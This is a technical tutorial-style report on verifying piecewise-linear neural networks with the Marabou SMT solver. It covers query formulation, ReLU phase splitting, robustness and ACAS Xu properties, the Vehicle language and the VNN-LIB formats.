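# SMT-based verification of piecewise-linear neural networks with Marabou

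## What the verifier is asked to decide

Marabou is a program for proving facts about neural networks. It takes a trained network, a condition on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs, and searches for an input that meets the first condition and produces an output that meets the second. It either finds one or proves that none exists. Such a proof covers every input that the first condition allows, usually infinitely many. Marabou is a tool for formal verification, the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof rather than testing to try to show that software behaves as it should.

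A specification for ordinary software can be complete. For example, a factorial routine should return the factorial of whatever number it receives. Neural networks rarely have such a specification. Nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat correctly, and Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic for that reason. People can specify narrower properties, such as that a small change to an image should not change its label, or that a collision-avoidance network should turn the aircraft right when an intruder comes from the left. Marabou checks one such property at a time, and the user has to supply it.

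### The network

A feed-forward neural network is a function that maps one list of numbers to another, layer by layer, without loops. The input layer holds the numbers the user supplies. Each neuron in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant, called its bias. In the hidden layers, which lie between the input and output layers, each neuron then applies an activation function to its sum. The most important one here is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, and they are fixed before verification begins.

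If v is the column of values in one layer, the next hidden layer has the values ReLU(W·v + c), where W is the weight matrix, c is the column of biases and ReLU acts on each entry separately. The output layer usually omits the ReLU.

The example used from here on has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and one output y:

- b1 = x, f1 = ReLU(b1)
- b2 = x − 0.5, f2 = ReLU(b2)
- y = f1 − 2·f2

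Each hidden neuron has two variables, b for its value before the ReLU and f for its value after. The letters stand for "backward-facing" and "forward-facing", since b connects the neuron to the layer behind it and f to the layer ahead. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) encodes networks this way, and Marabou inherited the encoding.

The graph of y against x is flat, then forms a single tent. For x ≤ 0, both ReLUs output zero, so y = 0. Between 0 and 0.5, only the first neuron contributes, so y = x, which rises to 0.5. Past x = 0.5, the second neuron also contributes, with weight −2, so y = x − 2(x − 0.5) = 1 − x, which falls to zero at x = 1.

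### The query

A verification query consists of a network N, an input property P and an output property Q. The verifier decides whether there is an input x for which P(x) and Q(N(x)) both hold. In the basic setting, P and Q are linear constraints, such as limits on single inputs or a comparison between two outputs.

An engineer normally wants to know whether *every* permitted input leads to acceptable behaviour. A program cannot check infinitely many inputs one by one, but it can search for a single exception, so the user makes Q the negation of the desired behaviour. For example, Katz and colleagues checked properties of prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The networks give each possible advisory a score, and the lowest is best. One property is that if the intruding aircraft is far away and much slower than one's own, the score for "clear of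 conflict" should stay below a certain threshold. In the query, P describes the distant, slow intruder, and Q is the condition that the score is at or above the threshold.

The two possible answers are SAT (satisfiable) and UNSAT (unsatisfiable). SAT means that some x in P has N(x) in Q. Since Q describes the unwanted behaviour, this x is a counterexample to the safety claim. UNSAT means that no such x exists, which proves the safety claim. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) defines the UNSAT case as N(x) lying outside Q for every x in P.

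Papers differ in whether they write the output property in negated form. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) uses Q for the negated property, as this report does. The tutorial slides *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) state the desired property and put an explicit "not" in front of it in the query. The search is the same either way, and UNSAT means that the desired property holds. The annual competition for these tools also uses the first convention. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a specification defines what would count as a counterexample, and that a tool proves the property by showing that the specification is unsatisfiable.

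Two queries about the example network will recur. Both have the input property −1 ≤ x ≤ 1.

- **Query A** has the output property y ≥ 0.4. It is SAT: x = 0.5 gives y = 0.5, and any x from 0.4 to 0.6 would do.
- **Query B** has the output property y ≥ 0.6. It is UNSAT, because the tent is only 0.5 high.

Query A refutes the safety claim that the output stays below 0.4, and query B proves the claim that it stays below 0.6.

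Anyone can check a SAT answer by running its input x through the network and looking at the output, but an UNSAT answer comes with no such witness. The competition's rules therefore require the tool that reported a violation to produce a valid counterexample when another tool disagrees.

Testing has the same asymmetry. A tester who tries the example network at x = −1, 0 and 1 sees the output 0 three times and might conclude that the network is constant. The inputs that satisfy query A fill a tenth of the input range, so twenty random tests would all miss them about one time in eight. With the output property y ≥ 0.499, the satisfying inputs fill only a thousandth of the range, but enough tests will probably still find one. For query B, no test will find a counterexample, and tests alone can't rule out a taller, thinner tent between two of the sampled points. The introduction to *A Unified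 View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) repeats Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing shows "the presence, not the absence of bugs". Earlier certification work had run ACAS Xu through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues point out that even this cannot prove a network free of faulty behaviour, since its inputs vary continuously.

A *sound* verifier gives only true answers. If it returns UNSAT, no such input exists, and if it returns SAT, one does. A *complete* verifier always reaches one of these two answers, given enough time. Soundness alone is not enough, since a program that answered "unknown" to every query would be sound but useless. Many practical methods give up some completeness for speed. Albarghouthi divides the field into constraint-based methods, which the literature also calls complete verification, and approximate methods based on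 abstraction. Marabou's core procedure is constraint-based, and in theory it is both sound and complete for networks built from ReLUs and similar functions. These guarantees may not hold for the implementation, which uses rounded arithmetic.

### Phases and linear programs

A linear program is a finite set of linear equations and inequalities over real variables. Solving it means finding values that satisfy all of them, or finding which of those values maximize or minimize a linear quantity. Verification mostly involves the first task. The standard method is the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig developed in the 1940s and which in practice solves very large systems easily.

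Nearly all the constraints in a verification query are linear. The weighted sums are linear equations, and P and Q are linear by assumption. Only the activation functions are nonlinear. For a ReLU with input b and output f, the pairs (b, f) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) are both valid, but their midpoint, (0, 0.5), is not, because ReLU(0) = 0. The midpoint of two solutions to a linear program is always a solution, so no set of linear constraints on b and f can describe a ReLU exactly.

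A ReLU with input b and output f can be described by two sets of linear constraints, one for each of its *phases*. In the active phase, b ≥ 0 and f = b. In the inactive phase, b ≤ 0 and f = 0. At b = 0 the phases agree, so either can be used. A constraint that becomes linear once one of finitely many cases is chosen is called a *piecewise-linear constraint*. Once a phase is fixed for every ReLU in the network, all the constraints are linear, and a simplex solver can solve the resulting linear program.

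A crude but correct verifier could therefore go through every combination of phases and solve a linear program for each. The query is SAT if at least one of these programs has a solution and UNSAT if none does. The example network has two ReLUs, so there are four combinations.

| First ReLU | Second ReLU | Inputs that fit | Output y | Query A: y ≥ 0.4 | Query B: y ≥ 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
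| inactive | inactive | −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 | 0 | no solution | no solution |
| active | inactive | 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | x | 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.5 | no solution |
| active | active | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1 − x | 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 | no solution |
| inactive | active | none | – | no solution | no solution |

The last row is empty because it requires both x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, regardless of the output property.

With n ReLUs there are 2ⁿ rows. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which is small by modern standards, and 2³⁰⁰ is about 2 × 10⁹⁰. At a billion linear programs per second, solving them all would take roughly 10⁷³ years. Many rows are empty, like the last one above, but the crude method can detect this only by solving them. Katz and colleagues note that the exponential blow-up also occurs in practice when a solver simply enumerates the cases, which limits this approach to very small networks. They also proved the problem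 NP-complete, which makes it unlikely that any algorithm avoids the blow-up on every network, so the realistic aim is to avoid it on the networks people care about.

### SMT and DPLL(T)

Marabou comes from the field of satisfiability modulo theories (SMT), which had already encountered this mixture of cases and arithmetic in the analysis of ordinary software. Barrett and Tinelli's *Satisfiability Modulo Theories* defines SMT as the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true when its symbols have their meaning in some background theory. The theory may concern integers, arrays or, for neural networks, linear arithmetic over the real numbers. SMT extends the older Boolean satisfiability problem, whose variables are only true or false. That problem is also called SAT, so a program that solves it is called a "SAT solver", and its result may also be reported as SAT or UNSAT.

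*Automated Verification of Neural Networks* (Leofante, Narodytska and colleagues, 2018) gives the small SMT formula (x ≥ y) ∧ (y > 0 ∨ x > 0) ∧ (y ≤ 0) as an example. An SMT solver first replaces each inequality with a letter, which gives A ∧ (B ∨ C) ∧ ¬B, where ¬B stands for y ≤ 0. A SAT solver, which handles only true/false variables, then finds that A and C must be true and B false. Next, a theory solver checks whether x ≥ y, x > 0 and y ≤ 0 can all hold at once. They can, for example when x = 1 and y = 0, so the formula is satisfiable. If they could not, the theory solver would return an explanation of the conflict, and the SAT solver would add it to the formula and try again.

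DPLL(T) is the general design behind this exchange. DPLL is named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, who developed the underlying Boolean search, and T stands for whichever theory the problem needs. For a ReLU network, the natural Boolean variables are the neurons' phases, with each variable true if its neuron is active and false if it is inactive. *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023) uses this encoding. The weighted sums and the input and output properties hold regardless of the phases, so they can stay inside the theory solver.

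The theory solver doesn't have to check the crude table row by row, because it can find a contradiction before every ReLU's phase is fixed. In query B, if only the first ReLU is fixed, as inactive, then f1 = 0 and y = −2·f2. A ReLU's output is never negative, so y is at most zero and cannot reach 0.6, whichever phase the second ReLU is in. This one check rules out two rows. In a network of 300 ReLUs, a contradiction found after fixing 20 of them rules out 2²⁸⁰ rows.

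Marabou splits a query into cases only when it has to. In the basic loop that Isac's tutorial describes, the solver first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints alone. If there are none, this part of the search is UNSAT. If it finds some, it checks whether they also satisfy the activation functions. If they do, they are a counterexample. If they don't, the solver splits the query into subqueries by case. The number of splits is the main factor in whether a query takes seconds or never finishes.

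### The line of tools

Sources differ on which work first verified a neural network, depending on what they count as verification. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* credits Zakrzewski, who in 2001 proposed a method for networks with a single hidden layer. In their survey, Leofante and colleagues regard that work as analytical and credit the first automated verification, in 2010, to two of their co-authors, Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella. Their approach replaced smooth activation functions with piecewise-linear approximations and passed the result to existing SMT solvers. It still scaled poorly when Pulina and Tacchella (2012) returned to the problem in *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks*, and Katz and colleagues put the limit at about 20 hidden nodes. Reluplex, in 2017, built the ReLU into the simplex algorithm and scaled to the ACAS Xu networks,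 which have 300 ReLUs each. Marabou followed in 2019 as a new implementation of the Reluplex procedure with its own linear-programming engine, at first supporting only ReLU and maximum functions. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a much-changed successor that supports more than ten types of non-linear function and no longer uses the Reluplex procedure by default. Most recently, *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents a verifier that combines Marabou, as the theory solver, with an off-the-shelf SAT solver, which brings it closer to the textbook DPLL(T) design than Marabou is.

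## Input and output properties that can be expressed

In its basic form, Marabou works with *linear* properties. A linear constraint has the form c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ d, or the same with ≥ or =, where d and the weights cᵢ are fixed numbers. A linear property is a conjunction of such constraints, all of which must hold. Katz and colleagues define properties this way for Reluplex, with one conjunction over the inputs and another over the outputs. The points that satisfy a linear property form a convex region with flat sides. Each input constraint usually limits a single input, so the input region is a box.

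Many requirements also need an "or". If the output of the example network should stay strictly between −0.1 and 0.6, a violation is any output with y ≥ 0.6 or y ≤ −0.1. No conjunction of linear constraints describes that set, because it has a gap in the middle. The user can instead pose one query for each alternative. The requirement holds if both queries are UNSAT, as they are here (the first is query B). Three alternatives in the input property and four in the output property require up to twelve queries.

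The other option is to put the "or" inside a single query. Wu and colleagues list disjunctive constraints among the piecewise-linear constraints that Marabou 2.0 supports. Each alternative in a disjunctive constraint is a conjunction of linear constraints, so choosing one makes the whole constraint linear, just as choosing a phase does for a ReLU.

### Strict inequalities and ties

Negating a requirement can produce a strict inequality, but linear-programming solvers normally accept only ≤, ≥ and =. The example network's output never exceeds 0.5, and the negation of that claim is y > 0.5, which no input satisfies. If the user writes y ≥ 0.5 instead, the answer becomes SAT, because x = 0.5 gives exactly 0.5. Writing y ≥ 0.501 restores the UNSAT answer but proves only that the output stays below 0.501. Katz and colleagues note that some versions of the simplex algorithm handle strict inequalities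 directly, but they omit strict inequalities from their presentation for simplicity. Without such a version, y ≥ 0.5 is the safer choice. It may produce a counterexample where y is exactly 0.5, which the requirement allows, but an UNSAT answer would prove that y always stays below 0.5, which is slightly stronger than the original claim.

Ties between outputs raise the same problem. A classifier usually chooses the class with the highest score, so if two classes tie for the highest score, the label depends on how the programmer breaks ties. Isac counts a tie as a violation by defining the unwanted outcome as some wrong class scoring at least as high as the right one. An UNSAT answer then proves that the right class always scores strictly higher than every other class.

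### Local robustness

Imperceptible changes to an image's pixels can change the answer of even very accurate image classifiers. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the example of a self-driving car whose vision system fails to recognise pedestrians for this reason. A network is *locally robust* at an input if no small change to that input alters the label. The size of a change is usually measured by the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any single pixel.

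Take a classifier for handwritten digits, with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels and ten outputs y₀ to y₉, and an image a that shows a 7. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and ε is the largest change allowed. The query is:

- **Input property:** aᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ aᵢ + ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1, for every pixel i from 1 to 784.
- **Output property:** y₀ ≥ y₇, or y₁ ≥ y₇, and so on, with one alternative for each of the nine wrong digits.

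The input property is a box with 784 dimensions. The user can pose nine queries that share this box and differ only in which wrong digit they test. If all nine are UNSAT, the network is robust at a. If any query is SAT, its solution is an altered image that the network misclassifies or scores as a tie between the correct digit and a wrong one.

Katz and colleagues tested five arbitrary inputs of one ACAS Xu network with five values of ε between 0.01 and 0.1. Three of the inputs were robust at every value. For the other two, the largest safe ε lay between 0.025 and 0.05, and a binary search could narrow that range.

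Such a proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input. It also falls well short of proving the network correct, since a network that classified every image as a 7 would pass the test at every image of a 7.

Users can also set input bounds to explain why a network assigns a particular label to an image. The user fixes some of the pixels at their exact values and lets the rest vary. If the label cannot change, the fixed pixels are enough to determine it. According to Wu and colleagues, researchers have used Marabou to find such explanations for networks that process images, text and robot sensor readings.

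### The ACAS Xu networks

Unlike local robustness, the ACAS Xu properties depend on what the inputs mean, and engineers can state them because each input is a physical quantity. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, originally used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. An array of 45 networks can replace the table in less than 3 MB. There is one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values, from 0 to 100 seconds, of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation.

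In each network, the 300 ReLUs form six hidden layers. The five inputs are:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to one's own heading, in radians counter-clockwise, so that positive angles are to the left
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to one's own, also in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", "weak left", "weak right", "strong left" and "strong right". A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The lowest score determines the choice, so the inequalities are the reverse of those for the digit classifier.

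Katz and colleagues define ten properties formally. Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards one's own aircraft:

- **Input property:** 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960.
- **Requirement:** "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score.
- **Output property (the negation):** the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores.

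Property 5 concerns a nearby intruder that approaches from the left:

- **Input property:** 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −3.141592 ≤ ψ ≤ −3.141592 + 0.005, 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 400, 0 ≤ v_int ≤ 400.
- **Requirement:** "strong right" has the lowest score.
- **Output property (the negation):** at least one of the other four scores is less than or equal to the score for "strong right".

The negation of property 3 is a conjunction, so one query per network is enough, while the negation of property 5 is a disjunction with four alternatives. Reluplex proved property 3 for all 42 networks it applies to, and property 5 for the one network it applies to.

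ψ runs from −π to π, so property 3 covers only intruders with ψ between 3.10 and π. An intruder with ψ = −3.12 is flying almost the same course as these, but the proof does not cover it.

A property can also be wrong. Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst of the five advisories for a distant, slow intruder. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks tested, but the behaviour was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. By contrast, the counterexample to property 8 confirmed a discrepancy between a network and the lookup table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining.

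### Several copies of a network

The properties so far concern one run of one network. Many other properties compare two runs or follow a sequence of runs. We can express these in the same form by including several copies of the network in the query, each with the same weights but its own variables.

Global robustness is the simplest case. Local robustness fixes one input a, whereas global robustness requires that *any* two nearby inputs produce similar outputs. Katz and colleagues encode two copies side by side, with inputs x and x′. For the example network, the query might have these constraints:

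- −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x′ ≤ 1
- −0.1 ≤ x − x′ ≤ 0.1
- y − y′ ≥ 0.2

This query is UNSAT because neither side of the tent is steeper than 1, so a change of 0.1 in the input changes the output by at most 0.1. With y − y′ ≥ 0.05 it would be SAT, for example at x = 0.3 and x′ = 0.2. The query is harder to solve because it has four ReLUs instead of two and the inputs can lie anywhere in the range rather than in a small box. Katz and colleagues could prove global robustness only for small networks.

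*Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems* (2022) deals with robots that a neural network steers without a map. A single decision can cause a collision, so checking for collisions takes only one copy of the network. The robot may also circle forever without reaching its target. To find such loops, which span several decisions, the query contains k copies of the network, one for each time step. Constraints link the state and chosen action at each step to the next state, and a final constraint makes the last state equal to the first. A solution gives a starting state to which the robot returns, after which it repeats the loop. Wu and colleagues report that Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based search found none, and that some of these loops also occurred in the real world. An UNSAT answer for one value of k does not exclude longer loops.

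Marabou's developers also applied it to Decima, a neural network that schedules computing jobs on a shared cluster. Decima scores every job stage that is ready to run and picks the highest-scoring one to run next. *Scalable Verification of GNN-Based Job Schedulers* (Wu, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) examines whether Decima is *strategy-proof*, meaning that users cannot get their jobs scheduled earlier by overstating what those jobs need.

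The query starts from a concrete situation in which Decima picks somebody else's job. For each ready stage of the dishonest user's job, the true total duration d and the true number of tasks n are constants. The declared values d′ and n′ are variables, with these constraints:

- d ≤ d′ ≤ 20d and n ≤ n′ ≤ 20n, so the user may exaggerate up to twentyfold
- d′/n′ ≥ d/n, so the declared average duration of a task does not fall

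The second constraint contains a ratio of variables, but because d and n are constants, it is equivalent to the linear constraint n·d′ ≥ d·n′. The unwanted outcome is that some stage of the dishonest user's job scores higher than every ready stage of the other jobs. This is a disjunction over the dishonest user's stages, where each alternative is a conjunction over the other jobs' ready stages.

Unlike robustness, strategy-proofness allows the decision to change, as long as it doesn't change in the liar's favour. The property held in the vast majority of the situations examined but failed in some, so Decima is not fully strategy-proof. Each proof covers one initial situation. Covering a whole set of situations would require a second copy of the network, and this is left to future work.

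### Hidden neurons and generated images

A query can also constrain neurons inside the network, since Marabou has variables for them. For example, setting the lower bound of a ReLU's input to zero requires the neuron to be active. Adding b2 ≥ 0 to query A shrinks the solutions from 0.4 ≤ x ≤ 0.6 to 0.5 ≤ x ≤ 0.6. Researchers had observed that certain patterns of active and inactive neurons seem to be associated with a fixed prediction. Marabou can check whether a pattern guarantees the prediction, and Wu and colleagues cite work that proved this for some patterns.

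Small independent pixel changes are a poor model of how outdoor conditions alter the images given to a classifier, but some realistic changes are still linear. For instance, uniform haze can be modelled by blending each pixel aᵢ of a fixed image with white to get (1 − t)·aᵢ + t, where t is the density of the haze. Since t is the only unknown, the input region has one dimension instead of hundreds.

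No simple formula describes how rain or snow changes an image, so *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) proposes learning the change with a generative model. This model, also a neural network, takes an image and a short list of numbers that describe the change, and produces an altered image. The user places the generator in front of the classifier and verifies the combined network. The input property limits the numbers, and the output property is the same as for local robustness. The Marabou team contributed a benchmark of this kind to the annual neural network verification competition, described in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024). Its generator slants handwritten digits by various amounts, and the task is to prove that the classifier still classifies them correctly.

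The proof covers the images that the generator can produce, which may differ from those a camera would record, so it is not a guarantee about weather. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges this limitation and recommends that people inspect both the generated changes and the counterexamples.

### What does not fit

Linear constraints cannot exactly express some input regions, such as the Euclidean ball of images x around an image a, because its definition, (x₁ − a₁)² + … + (xₙ − aₙ)² ≤ ε², contains squares. A user can verify the surrounding box instead. If the query over the box is UNSAT, so is the query over the ball. But with 784 pixels, the corners of the box are √784 = 28 times as far from a as the surface of the ball is, so a counterexample in the box may lie far outside the ball. Marabou 2.0 accepts products of two variables, but its complete search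 procedure does not handle them.

A query cannot express a probabilistic requirement either, such as "fewer than one failure per million flights", because it only checks whether a violation exists. For query A, Marabou would return a single input and would not show that a tenth of the input range violates the claim. A query also cannot express "for every input there is another input such that …", because all of its variables are existentially quantified.

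The most serious gap is that everyday concepts such as "pedestrian" or "cat" have no formula over pixels, so nobody can write "the network detects every pedestrian" as a query. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a related difficulty. A specification should cover only the inputs the network will receive in operation, but in most cases that set has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a small region around each training image. This is why so much work on image classifiers concerns local robustness, which people can write down by using labels that humans have already assigned in place of a formula for the concept.

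### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Even where a requirement has a formula, the formula is usually about metres and seconds, while the network receives rescaled numbers without units. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call the difficulty of connecting proofs at these two levels the *embedding gap*. Their example is a car on a straight road in a changing crosswind. A neural controller receives the current and previous readings of a position sensor, p and q, and returns a change in sideways velocity, v. The car stays on the road if the controller satisfies this condition:

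- If −3.25 ≤ p ≤ 3.25 and −3.25 ≤ q ≤ 3.25, then −1.25 < v + 2p − q < 1.25.

The network does not receive p and q themselves. Its inputs are x₀ = (p + 4)/8 and x₁ = (q + 4)/8, which map the range from −4 to 4 metres onto the range from 0 to 1. The limits ±3.25 become 0.09375 and 0.90625. Substituting p = 8x₀ − 4 and q = 8x₁ − 4 turns v + 2p − q into v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ − 4. The negated condition has two alternatives, so there are two queries, both with 0.09375 ≤ x₀ ≤ 0.90625 and the same limits on x₁:

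- v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≥ 5.25
- v + 16x₀ − 8x₁ ≤ 2.75

These constraints mix inputs and outputs, which Marabou allows. But they are hard to recognise as a statement about a car, and a mistake in the arithmetic would produce a valid proof of the wrong property.

Vehicle is a specification language and compiler that does this translation automatically. The user writes the condition in metres, together with the rescaling function, and the compiler produces the Marabou queries and converts any counterexample back into the original units. It can also compile the same specification into a loss function for training the network and a statement for Agda, an interactive theorem prover. Daggitt and colleagues used Agda to prove that the car never leaves the road if the controller meets the condition, the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25.

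Vehicle does not extend what Marabou can verify. If a specification is non-linear or mixes "for every" with "there exists", the compiler reports an error. Agda also relies on Vehicle's report that the network passed verification, since it does not check Marabou's reasoning.

### VNN-LIB 1.0 and 2.0

Users can build queries through Marabou's Python interface or supply them as files. The network is usually in an ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) file and the property in a separate file in VNN-LIB, the format the annual competition uses. A VNN-LIB 1.0 file lists assertions about variables whose names begin with X for inputs and Y for outputs.

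Version 1.0 was easy to read but loosely defined. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, point out that it had no formal grammar, so different tools accepted incompatible variants. Recent accounts differ on what it allowed. Ladner and colleagues say it could not express linear arithmetic, whereas Roy and colleagues say that version 2.0 offers the same arithmetic operations as version 1.0. It could also be very verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

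| | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | informal | formal |
| Number types | not stated | declared for each input and output |
| Networks in one query | one | several |
| Inputs and outputs per network | one array of each | several arrays of each |
| Hidden neurons | not available | available by name |
| Meaning of a query | informal | formal, with a version in Agda |

In version 2.0, query B looks like this, after a line that gives the version number:

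```
(declare-network tent
  (declare-input X real [1])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= Y[0] 0.6))
```

Deployed networks compute with rounded floating-point numbers, but many verifiers treat them as functions over exact real numbers. Version 1.0 did not specify which treatment a query required, whereas the types now do. A type such as `float32` requires the verifier to respect the rounding. The type `real` explicitly allows it to use exact arithmetic, and whoever writes the query accepts that the answer may be wrong for the deployed network. The type checker also rejects any comparison between values of different types.

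For global robustness, the user declares a second network and marks it `equal-to` the first, which means both use the same file. The marker `isomorphic-to` is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. A solver can then reuse what it has derived about one network when it analyses the other. Under version 1.0, users had to merge the copies into one large ONNX file, so they verified a different file from the one they deployed.

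The competition adopted the new format in 2026. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the regular track had a 2.0 version, and that tools could read most of these and fell back on the 1.0 version when a file contained an unknown construct. In both versions, users still have to negate the property themselves.

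## Networks that can be encoded

In theory, Marabou can always reach an answer for networks built from piecewise-linear functions. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) call a function of one variable piecewise linear if finitely many breakpoints divide the number line into intervals and the function has the form a·x + b on each interval, with a and b specific to that interval. The ReLU has one breakpoint, at 0, and two pieces, 0 and x. On the range −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, the tent of the example network has breakpoints at 0 and 0.5 and three pieces: 0, x and 1 − x.

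For functions of several variables, polyhedra take the place of intervals. A polyhedron is the set of points that satisfy finitely many linear inequalities. A function is piecewise linear if finitely many polyhedra cover its inputs and the function is linear on each one. Here, "linear" allows a constant term.

Sums and compositions of piecewise-linear functions are also piecewise linear.

- **Sum:** Where a region of g overlaps a region of h, both functions are linear, so g + h is too. The overlap is the set of points that satisfy both lists of inequalities, so it is a polyhedron. There are at most p·q overlaps.
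- **Composition:** Take a region where g(x) = A·x + c. The point g(x) lies in a given region of h if D·g(x) ≤ e, for some matrix D and column e. Substituting for g(x) gives D·(A·x + c) ≤ e, which is linear in x. The inputs that satisfy it form a polyhedron, and on that polyhedron h(g(x)) is a linear function of a linear function.

Weighted sums are linear, so if a network's activation functions are piecewise linear, each layer and the whole network are too. For example, feeding the tent into another neuron, ReLU(y − 0.25), gives a smaller tent. It is zero up to x = 0.25, rises as x − 0.25 until x = 0.5, falls as 0.75 − x until x = 0.75, and is zero from there on. The extra ReLU adds breakpoints where the old tent crosses height 0.25.

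The brute-force method of trying every combination of ReLU phases therefore generalizes to any piecewise-linear activation. A network with n neurons, each with at most k linear pieces, requires solving at most kⁿ linear programs.

### Variables, equations and bounds

Marabou works on a list of constraints, in which the network and the property look alike. Isac gives the general form: a matrix equation A·V = 0 over the column V of all variables, a lower and an upper bound for each variable, and activation constraints that link some of the variables. His example has no biases, but an equation in Marabou may also have a constant on the right. Query B then becomes:

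- **Variables:** x, b1, b2, f1, f2, a1, a2, y
- **Network equations:** x − b1 = 0, x − b2 = 0.5, f1 − 2·f2 − y = 0
- **Auxiliary equations:** f1 − b1 − a1 = 0, f2 − b2 − a2 = 0
- **Bounds:** −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, y ≥ 0.6, and f1, f2, a1 and a2 all at least 0
- **Activation constraints:** f1 = ReLU(b1), f2 = ReLU(b2)

The variables a1 and a2 are new. Each measures how far a ReLU's output exceeds its input, which is never a negative amount. They add no information, but they let Marabou fix a phase by changing a single bound:

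- **Active:** set a1 ≤ 0. Since a1 cannot be negative, it is zero, so f1 = b1. Since f1 ≥ 0, b1 ≥ 0 follows.
- **Inactive:** set f1 ≤ 0. Then f1 = 0 and b1 = −a1, so b1 ≤ 0.

Wu and colleagues explain the same technique for a maximum, y = max(x₁, x₂). These variables are unrelated to those in the example network. The preprocessor introduces two slack variables, a₁ = y − x₁ and a₂ = y − x₂, both at least zero. If x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, then y = 5, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0. The equations alone would also allow y = 6, with a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1. Requiring one of the slacks to be zero excludes this, so the two cases of the split are a₁ ≤ 0 and a₂ ≤ 0.

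This is meant to make the solver faster. The simplex algorithm keeps its equations in a table called the tableau. Adding an equation means recomputing the tableau from scratch, while changing a bound needs only a small update. The solver also no longer has to store a copy of the tableau at every split to return to it later. Wu and colleagues measured a reduction of over 50% in the running time of Marabou's simplex engine.

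The preprocessor also simplifies the query before the search starts. In query B, it can merge b1 with x because they are equal. If the input property were 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the first ReLU would always be active, and its constraint would become the equation f1 = b1.

### Activation functions with finitely many cases

Marabou 2.0's search procedure handles eight types of constraint exactly, by going through cases. Below, b is the input and f is the output.

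| Constraint | Cases |
|---|---|
| ReLU | b ≥ 0 and f = b; b ≤ 0 and f = 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | b ≥ 0 and f = b; b ≤ 0 and f = α·b, for a small fixed α such as 0.01 |
| Absolute value | b ≥ 0 and f = b; b ≤ 0 and f = −b |
| Sign | b ≥ 0 and f = 1; b < 0 and f = −1 |
| Maximum of n inputs | one case for each input: f equals it, and no other input is larger |
| Clip to the range from l to u | b ≤ l and f = l; l ≤ b ≤ u and f = b; b ≥ u and f = u |
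| Round | one case for each integer k: b is nearest to k, and f = k |
| Disjunction | one case for each alternative that the user lists |

The sign function jumps at zero, so one of its cases has a strict inequality. Relaxing b < 0 to b ≤ 0 allows both outputs when b = 0. A counterexample with b = 0 may therefore be false, and running the network on its input shows whether it is.

Rounding has infinitely many pieces over the whole number line, so it meets Sälzer and Lange's definition only when its input b is bounded. If b lies between −0.4 and 2.3, for instance, the only possible outputs are 0, 1 and 2.

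Disjunctions can express any piecewise-linear activation that has no constraint type of its own. For example, a function that maps small inputs to 0 and moves large ones 1 closer to 0 can be written, with input b and output f, as three alternatives: b ≤ −1 and f = b + 1; −1 ≤ b ≤ 1 and f = 0; or b ≥ 1 and f = b − 1.

Exact handling can still be slow. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) posed 36 robustness queries about a digit classifier with ReLU, sign and maximum functions. Marabou solved 18 of them within a limit of almost four hours per query.

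### Layers that add only equations

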